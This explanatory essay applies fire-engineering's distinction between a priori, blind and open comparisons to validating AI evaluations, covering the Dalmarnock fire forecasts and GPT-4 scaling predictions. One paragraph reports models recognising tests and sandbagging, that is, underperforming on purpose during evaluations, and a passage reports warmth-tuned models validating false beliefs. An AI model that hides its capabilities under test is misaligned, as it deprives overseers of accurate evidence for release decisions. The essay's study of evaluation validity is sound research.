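# Blind, open and a priori comparisons in validating AI evaluations

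## Three ways to compare a prediction with a test

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations consist of a set of prompts or tasks, a way of running a model on them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores when deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to judge that decision. The scores matter mainly as evidence of what the model will do outside the evaluation. For example, a model that refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests in a laboratory will presumably refuse most such requests from the public. To validate an evaluation, researchers derive a prediction from it, measure what actually happens, and compare the two. The measured result, called the *outcome*, may be a score on another test, the result of a laboratory trial, or the rate at which a system misbehaves among real users.

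Predictions based on AI evaluations often fail when checked. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be. Some tests measure the wrong thing, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Others miss what happens in use. The report cites an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a prediction based on benchmarks alone would have missed the change.

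How accurate a prediction must be depends on the claim it supports. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether an evaluation predicted every important kind of misbehaviour, whether it got the direction of change right, and how close its predicted rates were to the real ones. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need only the direction of change, but one who promises a regulator fewer than one failure in 10,000 conversations needs the rate.

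### Beard's classification

Fire engineers have argued for decades about how to make such comparisons fairly. They use computer models to predict how hot a room will get and how fast smoke will fill it, and they validate the models by burning things. Alan Beard (2000), in *On a priori, blind and open comparisons between theory and experiment*, sorted the comparisons in the literature into three generic types. Beard, a fire-safety researcher at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, described each type in an article for the Industrial Fire Journal (2008):

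- In an *a priori* comparison, the person using the fire model has "effectively" neither seen nor used any results from the experiment.
- In a *blind* comparison, the user has not seen all the results but has taken some limited data from the experiment as input, such as the rate at which the fire released heat or the fuel lost mass.
- In an *open* comparison, the user has seen data from the experiment, has possibly used them, and is free to adjust the input after a first comparison.

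Beard complained that most published comparisons were open, while engineers work a priori. Someone designing a building has to predict a fire that has not happened. Researchers were therefore testing models under easier conditions than those in which people relied on them. A company deciding whether to release an AI model likewise has no data yet from the use it wants to predict.

The middle category isolates one part of a prediction. If the user receives the measured burning rate, any remaining error comes from how the model moves heat and smoke around, not from a bad guess about the fire. *Evaluation of Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Klein-Heßling, Roewekamp and Riese, 2006) reports on an exercise in which participants simulated a pan of liquid fuel burning in a chamber with a floor of about 13 square metres. Their results spread much more widely when they lacked the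 burning rate than when they had it. Only two modellers attempted the simulation without it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But both also ran the same programs with the burning rate supplied, so the difference is less likely to have come from the people or the software.

Klein-Heßling and colleagues called the two versions "totally blind" and "semi-blind", which correspond to Beard's "a priori" and "blind". Other sources use these labels differently. Rein, Torero and colleagues (2009) treat "blind" and "a priori" as synonyms in *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test*. Rein (2008) does the same in *'a priori' vs 'a posteriori' modelling debate*, an online discussion among users of fire models, where "a posteriori" means open. The standards body ASTM has another type, "specified". Rein and colleagues explain it as a simulation in which the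 modeller receives a finished input file, but a developer who replied in Rein's discussion took it to mean only the most complete description of the scenario.

The term "blind" is hard to interpret without knowing who was blind to what. In one exercise that the German reactor-safety organisation GRS describes, participants calculated whether a burning bag of trash would ignite a cable tray. There was no actual fire, and so no measurements to hide. Participants still made their first calculations blind, but only to one another's results.

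For AI evaluations, the date of a prediction should count for more than it does in Beard's definitions, because once an outcome exists, readers have to trust that the predictors did not look at it or hear about it from a colleague. From here on, an *a priori prediction* is one that its makers fix before anyone runs the test or releases the system, using a description of the situation and earlier knowledge. A *blind prediction* is one that its makers fix without knowing the outcome, which may already exist. They may have used other measurements from the test, as Beard's definition of a blind prediction requires, or none. A forecast made a month after a fire by someone who had seen no data is therefore blind here, although it would fit Beard's definition of a priori. In an *open comparison*, the predictors knew the outcome when they made or adjusted the prediction.

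By these definitions, the main forecasts in Williams and colleagues are blind. The researchers froze their predictions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before inspecting the measurements from real use, but they had changed their method after the model's release.

### What the predictor knows and what the predictor can change

In an open comparison, as Beard defines it, the user has seen the data and may still adjust the input. These two conditions usually go together, but they don't have to. An *adjustable input* is anything the predictor or evaluator can change that affects the result, such as material properties in a fire model. An AI evaluation has more of these inputs. They include the *harness*, which is the software around a model during a test (its prompts, tools, memory and limits), and the amount of *elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, tools or training to bring out the most a model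 can do. They also include the instructions to graders, the rules for excluding data, and the choice of statistic.

Suppose a company will release a chat assistant on 1 June, and an evaluator has to predict what share of users' requests the assistant will refuse that month. At the end of June, the company counts 6% of requests as refused.

| Kind | What the evaluator has seen | What she may still change | What she does |
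| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A priori prediction | Test results for the new assistant and the refusal rate of the old one; no June data exist | Anything until she files; nothing afterwards | Files a prediction of 4% on 20 May |
| Blind prediction | The same, plus the topics of the June requests, but not the count of refusals | The weight of each topic in her test, until she files | Files 5% on 5 July, after which the company shows her its count |
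| Open comparison | Everything, including the 6% | Prompts, grading, exclusions and weights, with no deadline | Decides on 20 July that partial refusals should count, and now gets 6% |

The closest match in the table is also the weakest evidence, because she kept adjusting until the prediction and the test agreed. She may well be right that partial refusals should count, but the match can't be used to show that.

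The two middle columns can also vary independently. Suppose she has neither seen the count nor filed a prediction, and the company shows her its figure while she is still revising the grading rules. Her prediction changes from blind to open, perhaps without anybody noticing. The reverse happens when someone knows the outcome but has little left to adjust. For example, Williams and colleagues also applied their method to three earlier releases, for which the real rates already existed. A fixed procedure limits tuning in such a study, but researchers may still have chosen it partly because it did well on the old cases.

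Several devices let outsiders see both columns. A *preregistration* is a dated public record of hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the researchers see the outcomes. An *amendment* is a recorded change to such a plan or prediction, with its date and a note of what the researchers had seen by then. A late amendment may be sensible, and the record lets readers judge whether it is. A *held-out set* is the test items or answers that the organisers keep from the people who build or tune the system.

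A *baseline forecast* is a simple prediction that a better method must beat, such as "the same rate as last time". If the old assistant in the invented case refused 5.5% of requests, the baseline is closer to 6% than either of the evaluator's sealed forecasts. Her forecasts, though honest, would then be less accurate than reusing the old rate, which requires no new evaluation. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than a baseline of this kind, the previous model's rates.

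### Four parties who can be kept from information

In a fire test, the predictor is the main person whose information must be limited, because a sofa burns the same way whether or not anyone has forecast its temperature. In an AI evaluation, the information available to at least four parties can affect the result: the predictor, the developer, the grader and the tested model.

The predictor should not know the outcome, for reasons given below. A separate problem is that a developer who has the test questions can tune the system to them, either deliberately or by letting them slip into the training data. The score then no longer predicts anything beyond the test. A held-out set addresses this problem but does not stop the predictor from seeing the outcome.

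The grader is the person or program that labels each answer, for example as a refusal or not. Many answers are borderline, and a human grader who knows that the forecast was 4%, or which company's model wrote an answer, can unintentionally favor one label for them. Williams and colleagues use a language model as grader, and their method calls for fixing its instructions before release. This removes an adjustable input but does not hide the forecast or the source of the answer, so a careful study may want both protections.

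A tested model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They also point to experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model behaves better under test than it does with the public, a prediction can still be wrong even if it is a priori, preregistered and carefully graded. One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues take the opening of real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next reply.

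### Why knowing the outcome weakens the check

An open comparison can mislead even when the modellers are honest. Rein and colleagues observe that the large majority of studies comparing fire simulations with experiments found reasonable agreement, but that in most of them the modellers ran the simulations after the test, with good access to the data. Knowing how the fire developed can bias the modelling, and the published results may not mention this. By contrast, the forecasts that Rein and colleagues collected before their own test fire varied widely. Hindsight probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because their fire was in a fully furnished room and so was probably harder to predict.

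Hindsight affects an evaluator's judgement. Once she knows that the assistant refused 6% of requests, she can easily think of reasons to expect 6%, and the earlier reasons to expect 3% look naive. She cannot recover what she would have said in May, however hard she tries to be fair, but if she has a dated prediction she doesn't need to reconstruct it.

The other problem is that the same data can usually be analysed in several ways. She has to decide whether a polite half-answer counts as a refusal, whether to count requests or whole conversations, whether to drop duplicate prompts, and whether to leave out languages in which the grader is unreliable. These four choices give 16 analyses, all of them defensible. Suppose they produce rates between 3% and 8%. Her first analysis gives 3%, which she knows to be wrong, so she looks for a mistake and finds the duplicates. Removing them gives 4.5%,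 so she looks again, and she stops when she reaches 6%. Each correction may have been a real improvement, but she stopped making them because of the result. If she had believed the answer was 3%, she might have left the duplicates in. The chance of a lucky match also grows with every analysis she tries.

Engineers call a version of this tuning. McDermott and Rein, in *Special Issue on Fire Model Validation*, recommend validating each component of a fire model independently, mainly to prevent modellers from tuning several parameters at once until the model fits a complicated case. The errors from two wrong settings can cancel out in the fire used for tuning but not in the next one. The same could happen with a test that uses too many hostile prompts and too lenient a grader.

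### What an open comparison is good for

A blind prediction that misses badly shows that something is wrong but often gives little clue as to what. The developer who answered Rein, who works on the fire simulator FDS, wrote that learning that eight people had simulated a complicated fire and got widely different results "does not tell me what to work on, other than everything." The fault might lie in how the model treats solids or gases, or with the user. The developer preferred to work in stages, checking first whether the model carries heat and smoke correctly from a known source such as a gas burner, then whether it predicts how sprinklers and smoke detectors respond, and only then whether it predicts the growth of the fire itself.

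That argument seems right about diagnosis, but it does not answer Beard's question of how far to trust a prediction about a building that has never burned. An open comparison can find the cause of an error because the investigator can change one input at a time and see whether the prediction gets closer to the test result. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4. Once they had real conversations with the new model, they could separately measure the error from using an older model's conversations and the error from imperfectly copying the environment in which the model runs. They could not measure either one before the model's release.

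Repairs from such work need to be tested against a new outcome, which is expensive to get in fire science. The FDS developer's team planned to rerun all its old validation cases after every upgrade and could not afford new full-scale fires each time, so the comparisons that had started under stricter conditions had all effectively become open. AI developers can get new outcomes more easily because every model release produces one. A team that has tuned its method openly on the last model can seal a forecast for the next.

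## The Dalmarnock fire test: ten predictions of one burning flat

Rein and colleagues collected forecasts of a fire in Dalmarnock, a district of Glasgow. In July 2006 a team from the University of Edinburgh, led by José Torero, furnished the living room of a flat in a 23-storey tower block and set fire to it. The room measured 3.5 by 4.75 metres and held a two-seat sofa, two desks with computers, and three bookcases full of books and files. More than 270 thermocouples recorded the temperature at different places and heights. The team lit a wastepaper basket containing newspaper and about half a litre of heptane. The basket stood between the sofa and a bookcase, under a blanket hanging over the sofa's arm.

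The fire stayed on and around the sofa for about four and a half minutes. Then the first bookcase caught fire, and 300 seconds after ignition the room reached *flashover*, the stage at which nearly everything that can burn in a room ignites almost at once. At 800 seconds someone broke one pane of the living-room window from outside. Firefighters put the fire out after 19 minutes.

A wrong forecast would not mean much if a second fire in the same room might have gone quite differently. The team therefore burned an identically furnished flat two floors below, with less heptane and far more ventilation. Its time to flashover was within 10 seconds of the first flat's. Two fires are a small sample, but they suggest that random variation between fires can't explain a forecast that is wrong by several minutes.

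### What the teams knew and what they assumed

Seven teams submitted ten simulations. Eight used the fire simulator FDS, which divides the space into small cells and calculates how gas and heat move between them. The other two used CFAST, a simpler program that treats each room as a hot layer of smoke above a layer of cooler air. The organisers allowed any program, but users of other programs declined the invitation or withdrew.

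The organisers gave every team the dimensions of the flat, a measured plan of the furniture, 50 photographs, a description of each item and its materials, the state of the doors and windows, and weather data. They had also burned a copy of the sofa and the basket in a laboratory and measured the *heat release rate*, the fire's power, before putting the fire out once a third of the sofa had burned. They told the teams when the window pane was broken. Rein and colleagues note that engineers simulating a fire like this usually have far less information.

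The teams still had to decide how the remaining two thirds of the sofa would burn, how much faster it would burn in a hot room than in a laboratory, when the books and plastics would ignite, and when the other windows would fail. *A Priori Modelling of Fire Test One* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2007), a chapter of a book on the tests, describes what each team chose. Many of the values came from handbooks or from the programs' own databases. One simulation represented a low table with the curve for a burning television set, because that curve was in the CFAST database.

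The teams disagreed on whether to use the sofa measurement. In symposium slides also titled *A Priori Modelling of Fire Test One*, Rein, Torero and colleagues counted five simulations that left it out and three that extended it past the end of the laboratory fire. Some modellers thought the measured fire grew too slowly, and others rejected the measurement because it stopped before the peak.

### How blind the forecasts were

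Most of the teams worked after the fire, which newspapers had covered. The organisers could not tell who had seen the coverage, so they put the teams on an equal footing by giving everyone selected articles and a five-minute video, which showed the fire from outside the building and the living room before and after it. This material told the teams that the fire had not died out early, and the burnt-out room strongly suggested flashover. The teams also had the time of the window breakage from the test. None of this revealed the temperatures or the time of flashover, so the forecasts were mostly blind in the sense used here, although Rein and colleagues call them a priori.

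The Edinburgh modellers were a special case because their own colleagues ran the experiment. The organisers kept the modellers apart from the experimenters, and the modellers submitted their input file before the fire, so theirs was an a priori prediction. According to the 2007 chapter, though, all the simulations included the window breaking at about the time given to the teams. The experimenters may have planned that time in advance, but neither publication explains how it got into a file finished before ignition.

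The organisers also restricted what teams could do with a forecast after submitting it. In the 2022 podcast episode *Experiments that changed fire science pt. 1* (Fire Science Show), Guillermo Rein, who led the exercise, recalled that one team asked to replace a simulation a few days before the deadline. The original stayed in the comparison and turned out to be the best of all the forecasts on heat release rate. The story shows how little the modellers could tell in advance about which of their forecasts to trust, though Rein was speaking 16 years later and was not certain which team it was.

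The organisers had also promised to share the results however bad they were. According to Rein, participants in at least two earlier similar exercises never published their results because they were so unhappy with them. Keeping the outcome from the predictors would have achieved little if only those who predicted well had published their predictions.

### The results

The table lists the forecasts, with the temperatures as published in 2007 and again in 2009. The letters are the organisers' labels.

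| Simulation | Program | How the modellers set the starting fire | Flashover (s), 2009 | Peak smoke temperature (°C), 2007 | Peak smoke temperature (°C), 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | CFAST | Curve from a different sofa | 850 | 792 | 790 |
| A2 | FDS | Curve from a different sofa | 290 | 1026 | 500 |
| B | FDS | Replica sofa, with the rest left to burn | 840 | 1070 | 690 |
| C | CFAST | Replica sofa as measured | None | 211 | 200 |
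| D1 | FDS | Standard growth curve | 200 | 720 | 720 |
| D2 | FDS | Replica sofa as measured | 80 | 1153 | 1150 |
| E1 | FDS | Small basket fire | 180 | 900 | 900 |
| E2 | FDS | Growth curve timed to match E1 | 180 | 1170 | 610 |
| F1 | FDS | Replica sofa, extended, peak raised 20% | 720 | 590 | 590 |
| F2 | FDS | Replica sofa, extended, peak raised 40% | 850 | 650 | 720 |
| Measured | | | 300 | 750 | 750 |

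Four simulations predicted flashover near 800 seconds, four predicted it at 200 seconds or earlier, and one predicted no flashover. The remaining simulation, A2, would be nearly perfect at 290 seconds, but the 2007 chapter gives its time as 780 seconds. Rein and colleagues write in the text of their 2009 paper that no simulation predicted the time accurately, which fits the 780-second figure better.

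Simulations C and D2 both used the sofa measurement as supplied. One predicted the coolest fire of the ten, at about 200 °C, and the other predicted 1150 °C, the hottest in the 2009 list. They used different programs, so the modellers' choices do not fully explain the difference, but it still shows that the measurement alone did little to constrain the predicted temperature.

In the 2007 figures, the ten forecasts of peak temperature ranged from 72% below the measured 750 °C to more than 50% above it. Only two came within 10% of the measurement, and the typical forecast missed by 244 °C. The average of the ten was 828 °C, only 10% too high, because the forecasts that were too hot offset those that were too cold. An engineer normally has only one simulation to rely on, so the typical miss matters more to her than the error of the average.

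The average is also less reliable than it looks. The temperatures in the 2009 paper average 687 °C, which is 8% too low. The 2007 table lists the maximum temperature of the smoke layer, while the 2009 table lists its maximum *average* temperature. This may explain why the figures for A2, B and E2 fell by between 380 and 560 °C. The forecasts were fixed by then, but the organisers could still choose which statistic to report, and that choice could change whether the predictions looked too high or too low on average.

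A simulation could predict one quantity well and others badly. Simulation E1 predicted the heat release rate to within 10% and the temperature of the smoke layer to within 30%, but it was far off on the layer's height, which determines whether people can still see and breathe. As the fire grew, it overestimated some local temperatures by up to 200%. Its accuracy on heat release also deserves some caution, because the measured rate had large error bars. Most of the other simulations underestimated the heat release rate by 30% to 90%.

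The forecasts agreed best with one another and with the measurements after the window broke. Rein and colleagues attribute this to every team knowing when that happened. The physics of the fire probably helped too. After flashover nearly everything in the room is burning, so which item caught fire first matters less, and the fire's power depends largely on how much air comes through the openings. Knowing when the window broke was therefore most useful at this stage. The exercise can't separate these explanations, because no team had to forecast without knowing the time.

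### Fitting the fire afterwards

Wolfram Jahn, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, later simulated the same fire with Rein and Torero, with access to all the measurements. He used FDS version 4, as the teams had, but his results were much closer to the measurements.

Jahn mainly adjusted the heat release rate during the growth of the fire. The experimenters had not measured it in the flat, because their method only worked after flashover. Jahn first tried the curve from the laboratory sofa, then one from another copy burned for the purpose. The two curves differed by more than 200%, and neither reproduced the temperatures in the flat. After about a year, he concluded that the blanket over the arm of the sofa in the flat had helped the fire spread faster than in the laboratory. He had no measurements of the burning blanket, so he constructed a curve that allowed for it and compared the simulated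 temperatures with the real ones.

On the podcast Fire Science Show, Rein put the remaining error at roughly 20% for the average temperature. He also mentioned 50%, apparently for temperatures at single points. The host, fire researcher Wojciech Węgrzyński, noted that some temperature profiles near doors and windows still looked quite different from the measurements. Even so, agreement with the measurements was much better than in the blind forecasts. In their 2009 paper, Rein and colleagues describe the work as very laborious, with repeated comparisons and fine-tuning until the agreement was acceptable.

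The close fit does not show that FDS could have predicted the fire. Jahn chose the heat release rate because it gave the right temperatures, so those temperatures can't count as evidence for it. He could also adjust one value for every 30 seconds, or ten values before flashover alone, which is enough to reproduce almost any rise in average temperature. And he learned that the blanket mattered by studying this particular fire. The forecasters had photographs of the room, but according to Rein nobody knew beforehand that the blanket would be important, and in another flat the decisive detail might be a curtain.

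The fit still supports Jahn's narrower view that FDS can model how heat and smoke move around a room reasonably well if the user supplies the right fire. Once the average temperature matched, he checked how the simulated heat was distributed through the room at selected times and found the results consistent with the measurements. He later had to defend this view in court, after reconstructing the timeline of a fire as an expert witness. The opposing lawyer quoted the Dalmarnock paper to argue that such modelling doesn't work. Jahn answered that in the court case he knew what the fire had been and was only calculating its effects.

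### Releasing one measurement at a time

The Dalmarnock forecasters had no measured heat release rate from the flat, while Jahn had all the measurements. Comparing their results shows that the extra information helped, but not which piece of it helped most. An international project on fire models for nuclear power plants, which began in 1999, dealt with this by releasing measurements in stages. Röwekamp, Dreisbach and colleagues (2008) summarise its five exercises in *International Collaborative Fire Modeling Project (ICFMP)*. In the burning-pan exercise described above, modellers first worked blind, then received the burning rate for a semi-blind stage, and finally received all the results for an open stage.

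Kevin McGrattan of the US standards institute NIST, where FDS was developed, had the program calculate the burning rate in the blind stage. Klein-Heßling and colleagues report that the simulated fire reached about 3 megawatts almost immediately, whereas the real one took several minutes. They explain that FDS let fuel vapour burn as soon as it mixed with oxygen, whatever the temperature, so the simulated flames covered the whole pan at once instead of spreading across it. In a second test with a smaller door opening, the simulated fire repeatedly ran short of oxygen and recovered, and it missed a large peak that the real fire reached after about 15 minutes. When McGrattan put in the measured burning rate, most of his gas temperatures fell within the margin allowed by the uncertainty in that rate, so the burning rate had been the main source of error in those temperatures.

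In the blind stage, Stewart Miles of the British research organisation BRE used a constant burning rate of 0.039 kilograms per second from published engineering data rather than trying to calculate the rate. He also tried a value 40% lower. Klein-Heßling and colleagues call the results with the higher value "quite encouraging", although a constant rate could not reflect the changes during the fire. A simple estimate can therefore partly replace a missing measurement, but Miles could not know which of his two values was better until he saw the test results.

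The semi-blind stage also showed which errors the burning rate did not explain. Röwekamp and colleagues scored each simulation on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is an error of 100%. For gas temperatures, most simulations scored between 0.1 and 0.6. The surface temperatures of test plates in the chamber were much harder to predict, and one semi-blind calculation scored about 2.5. Those modellers had the right burning rate, so the error must have come from something else, probably how the programs calculated the heat reaching the plates and passing into them. This is a serious weakness for a nuclear plant, where the question is often whether a cable will get hot enough to fail.

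Releasing data in stages works only if the released measurements are correct, because otherwise measurement errors can be mistaken for errors in the modeller's program. In another exercise, participants first received an estimate of the size of the fire and later the measured fuel supply, and the uncertainty in that input caused much discussion about what the comparisons meant. In the pan exercise, the weight measurements became unreliable late in the second test, so Röwekamp and colleagues scored only the first 800 seconds.

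Modellers can also adjust an input after they receive it. Miles used 75% of the measured burning rate in some calculations because his program did not account for the heat that soot radiates away. That was a physical reason to reduce the rate, but not to choose exactly 75%. For the second test he also tried 100% and 50%, and found that 75% generally came closest to the measurements. Choosing 75% for that reason would turn a semi-blind calculation into an open one.

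### Whether the user belongs in the test

Many fire modellers took the Dalmarnock results as an attack on FDS, and some objected that the exercise had tested the people using the software. Rein recalled colleagues telling him to publish a paper on "user effects" instead, meaning errors introduced by the person running the program.

The results partly support them. Eight of the ten simulations used the same version of FDS, yet their flashover times ranged from 80 to 850 seconds. Rein and colleagues themselves conclude that most of the spread came from the inputs the modellers chose. In the nuclear exercise, McGrattan and M. Dey of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both ran FDS with the measured burning rate, and their gas temperatures were about equally accurate, with scores of roughly 0.2 in the first test and 0.3 to 0.4 in the second. This comparison covers only two users and a simpler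 fire, but it suggests that users' results differ much less once they no longer have to guess how the fire grows.

The evidence doesn't suggest that this user effect came from incompetence. Rein described most of the participants as well-known experts whose professional opinion people relied on. Predictions also varied within teams. D1 and D2 apparently came from the same team and used the same program, but they peaked at 720 and 1150 °C. The modellers prescribed the heat release rate in one and had FDS predict the spread of the flames in the other. Both approaches were reasonable, and the modellers could not have used the program's manual to settle which was right for this flat.

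A better objection is that the exercise left out part of what users normally do. The organisers asked for the most accurate forecast possible, without the cautious assumptions and safety factors that engineers add when they design a building, so the errors at Dalmarnock are not the errors of a finished design. Rein and colleagues accept in the 2007 chapter that some of the forecasts might be good enough for simple engineering purposes if the engineer allows for their inaccuracy. The allowance would have to be large, because most of the simulations underestimated the power of the fire.

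Rein answers the objection about users by saying that engineering can't happen without them. He distinguishes the model, which is mostly mathematics, from modelling, which is what an engineer does with it. The people who live in a building depend on the modelling, including the engineer's guess about the sofa. That seems right for judging how far to trust a forecast, since nobody receives a forecast from FDS alone. To find out how much of the error comes from their program, the developers need a different experiment, in which several users simulate the same fires, first with their own inputs and then with identical ones.

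## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

The Dalmarnock modellers could work from a smaller fire, in which a replica of the sofa burned in a laboratory. AI developers can likewise train small models before a large one. OpenAI could not tune the full training run for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, by trial and error, so it trained much smaller models with the same methods and extrapolated from them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of how well GPT-4 would predict text and one of how often it would solve programming problems.

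### How OpenAI made the forecasts

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. The *loss* measures how poorly the model does this, so lower is better. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, and fitted a curve to the small models:

L(C) = a · Cᵇ + c

C is the amount of computation used in a training run, or compute, and L(C) is the model's final loss. c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nothing can predict every next word. a and b describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, so b must be negative. Each of the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

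It is hard to translate a loss into things a model can do. OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a public set of problems that ask for a short function in the programming language Python. The formula was:

−Eₚ[log pass(C)] = α · C⁻ᵏ

Here pass(C) is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed for a model trained with compute C. Eₚ is the average over P, a chosen set of problems. The logarithm of a pass rate is negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the left side 0 for a model that always succeeds and larger for a model that fails more often. The positive constants α and k come from fitting the formula to the small models, and a larger k means faster improvement with compute. OpenAI's chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so on that scale α is the forecast of the left side for GPT-4.

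In an invented example, the left side is 4 for a model trained with a thousandth of the large model's compute. It falls by 40% with every tenfold increase in compute, to 2.4, 1.44 and then 0.86 at full size. If all the problems are equally hard, these four values correspond to pass rates of about 2%, 9%, 24% and 42%. The forecaster has to predict the 42% using only models that pass at most about 2% of the time.

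The formula averages the logarithms of the pass rates, which gives a different result from the ordinary average when problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, its average pass rate is 26%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 10%. OpenAI's forecast was therefore of a different quantity from GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67%.

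### What the forecasts left out and got wrong

The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the formula can't include a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

OpenAI published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This is a little surprising, since small models solve those problems most often and so provide the most data. OpenAI also mentions that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, which may explain the miss. When the predicted score is close to perfect, one such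 problem can pull the average below the forecast.

Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable for testing the formula, but it limits the formula's use for safety. A developer worried about a model's ability to break into computers most wants to know when a model will first do something that every smaller model fails at, and the formula has no data on such tasks.

OpenAI also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

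### What an outsider can check

OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended, and states that it used only information from before training began. If so, the forecasts were a priori predictions. Registering them before training ended does not guarantee this, because testing a partly trained GPT-4 would have given a strong hint of the final result. OpenAI's account of the forecasts includes neither a registration date nor the registered figures, so the forecasts do not count as preregistered.

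At Dalmarnock the organisers burned the flat and published everyone's errors, whereas OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 forecast, trained the model, ran the test and chose what to publish. Outsiders can run HumanEval on GPT-4 themselves, but they can't reconstruct the forecast curve because they lack the small models' results. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The loss forecast is even harder to check because the loss was measured on private code. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI made other forecasts that it left out.

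None of this suggests that OpenAI misreported its results. It disclosed a miss and had a practical reason to want an honest forecast, since a large deviation could have revealed a fault in an expensive training run. A developer could remove some of the doubt by filing its forecast with an outside body before training starts, even if the forecast stayed secret until release. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

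The missing compute figures are a wider problem. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled a record of 62 AI systems and found no training compute figures for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the selection. Outsiders cannot use either of OpenAI's formulas without that figure.

Outsiders can still publish forecasts. One blogger posted predictions about GPT-4 in February 2023, using scaling laws and what was known about GPT-3. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the blogger judged the predictions of the loss and of some capabilities fairly accurate. OpenAI had presumably trained and tested the model by February, so the predictions were blind rather than a priori. But they were public, and the blogger had far less information than OpenAI.

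### Forecasting from public scores

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models for one forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 models that others had already trained. Their main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer trains in a similar way. They collected each model's scores on eight widely used benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and languages other than English.

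Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores provide much less information than eight independent measurements would. Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

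They then used the three sums to predict accuracy on a harder task:

Y = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + d), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Y is the accuracy, S₁ to S₃ are the model's three capability measures, and the weights w₁ to w₃ and the constant d come from the fit. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises quickly and levels off. An ability that seems to appear suddenly when researchers have data from five models may follow such a curve when they have data from dozens.

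Each measure is a sum of benchmark scores, so anyone can work out a prediction from those scores. For example, the scores that Ruan and colleagues list for Meta's Llama 2 models give a predicted accuracy on two-digit multiplication of about 43% for the smallest model and 88% for the largest. A reader can repeat this with a pocket calculator, but cannot do the same for OpenAI's forecast.

The weights reflect correlations between scores and don't establish that one skill causes another. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, a multilingual language test called XWinograd has a weight of 34.27. If a model with a predicted score of 50% on subtraction gained five points on XWinograd and its other scores stayed the same, its predicted score would rise to 85%. Such a large increase is hard to believe, which suggests caution in applying the formula to a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

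The formulas also need the finished model's scores on the easier benchmarks. In this respect they resemble the semi-blind simulations of the burning pan. A forecast made before training would have to start from compute. Within a model family, the first capability measure rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family has its own line, and nobody knows a new family's line in advance. Observational scaling laws are therefore more useful for guessing the result of an expensive test from cheap ones than for deciding whether to train a model.

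### Back-tests and advance predictions

In a *back-test*, researchers fit a formula to older or weaker models and test how well it predicts the existing scores of newer or stronger ones. An advance prediction concerns models not yet released. Ruan and colleagues did both. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them after four months. By September they had 20 new models to check them against, from eight families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

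| Test by Ruan and colleagues | Did the scores exist when they fitted the formulas? | What they could still change | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 stronger models, predicted from 47 weaker ones | Yes | Tasks, number of measures, line between weak and strong | Accurate on four tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly |
| GPT-4 and Claude 2 on tasks with many steps | Yes | The same | Accurate |
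| 20 models released after May 2024 | No | Little | Accurate on the four tasks, "a bit off" on mathematics without written reasoning |
| Harder benchmarks from a newer leaderboard | Yes | Benchmarks, line between weak and strong | Reasonable |

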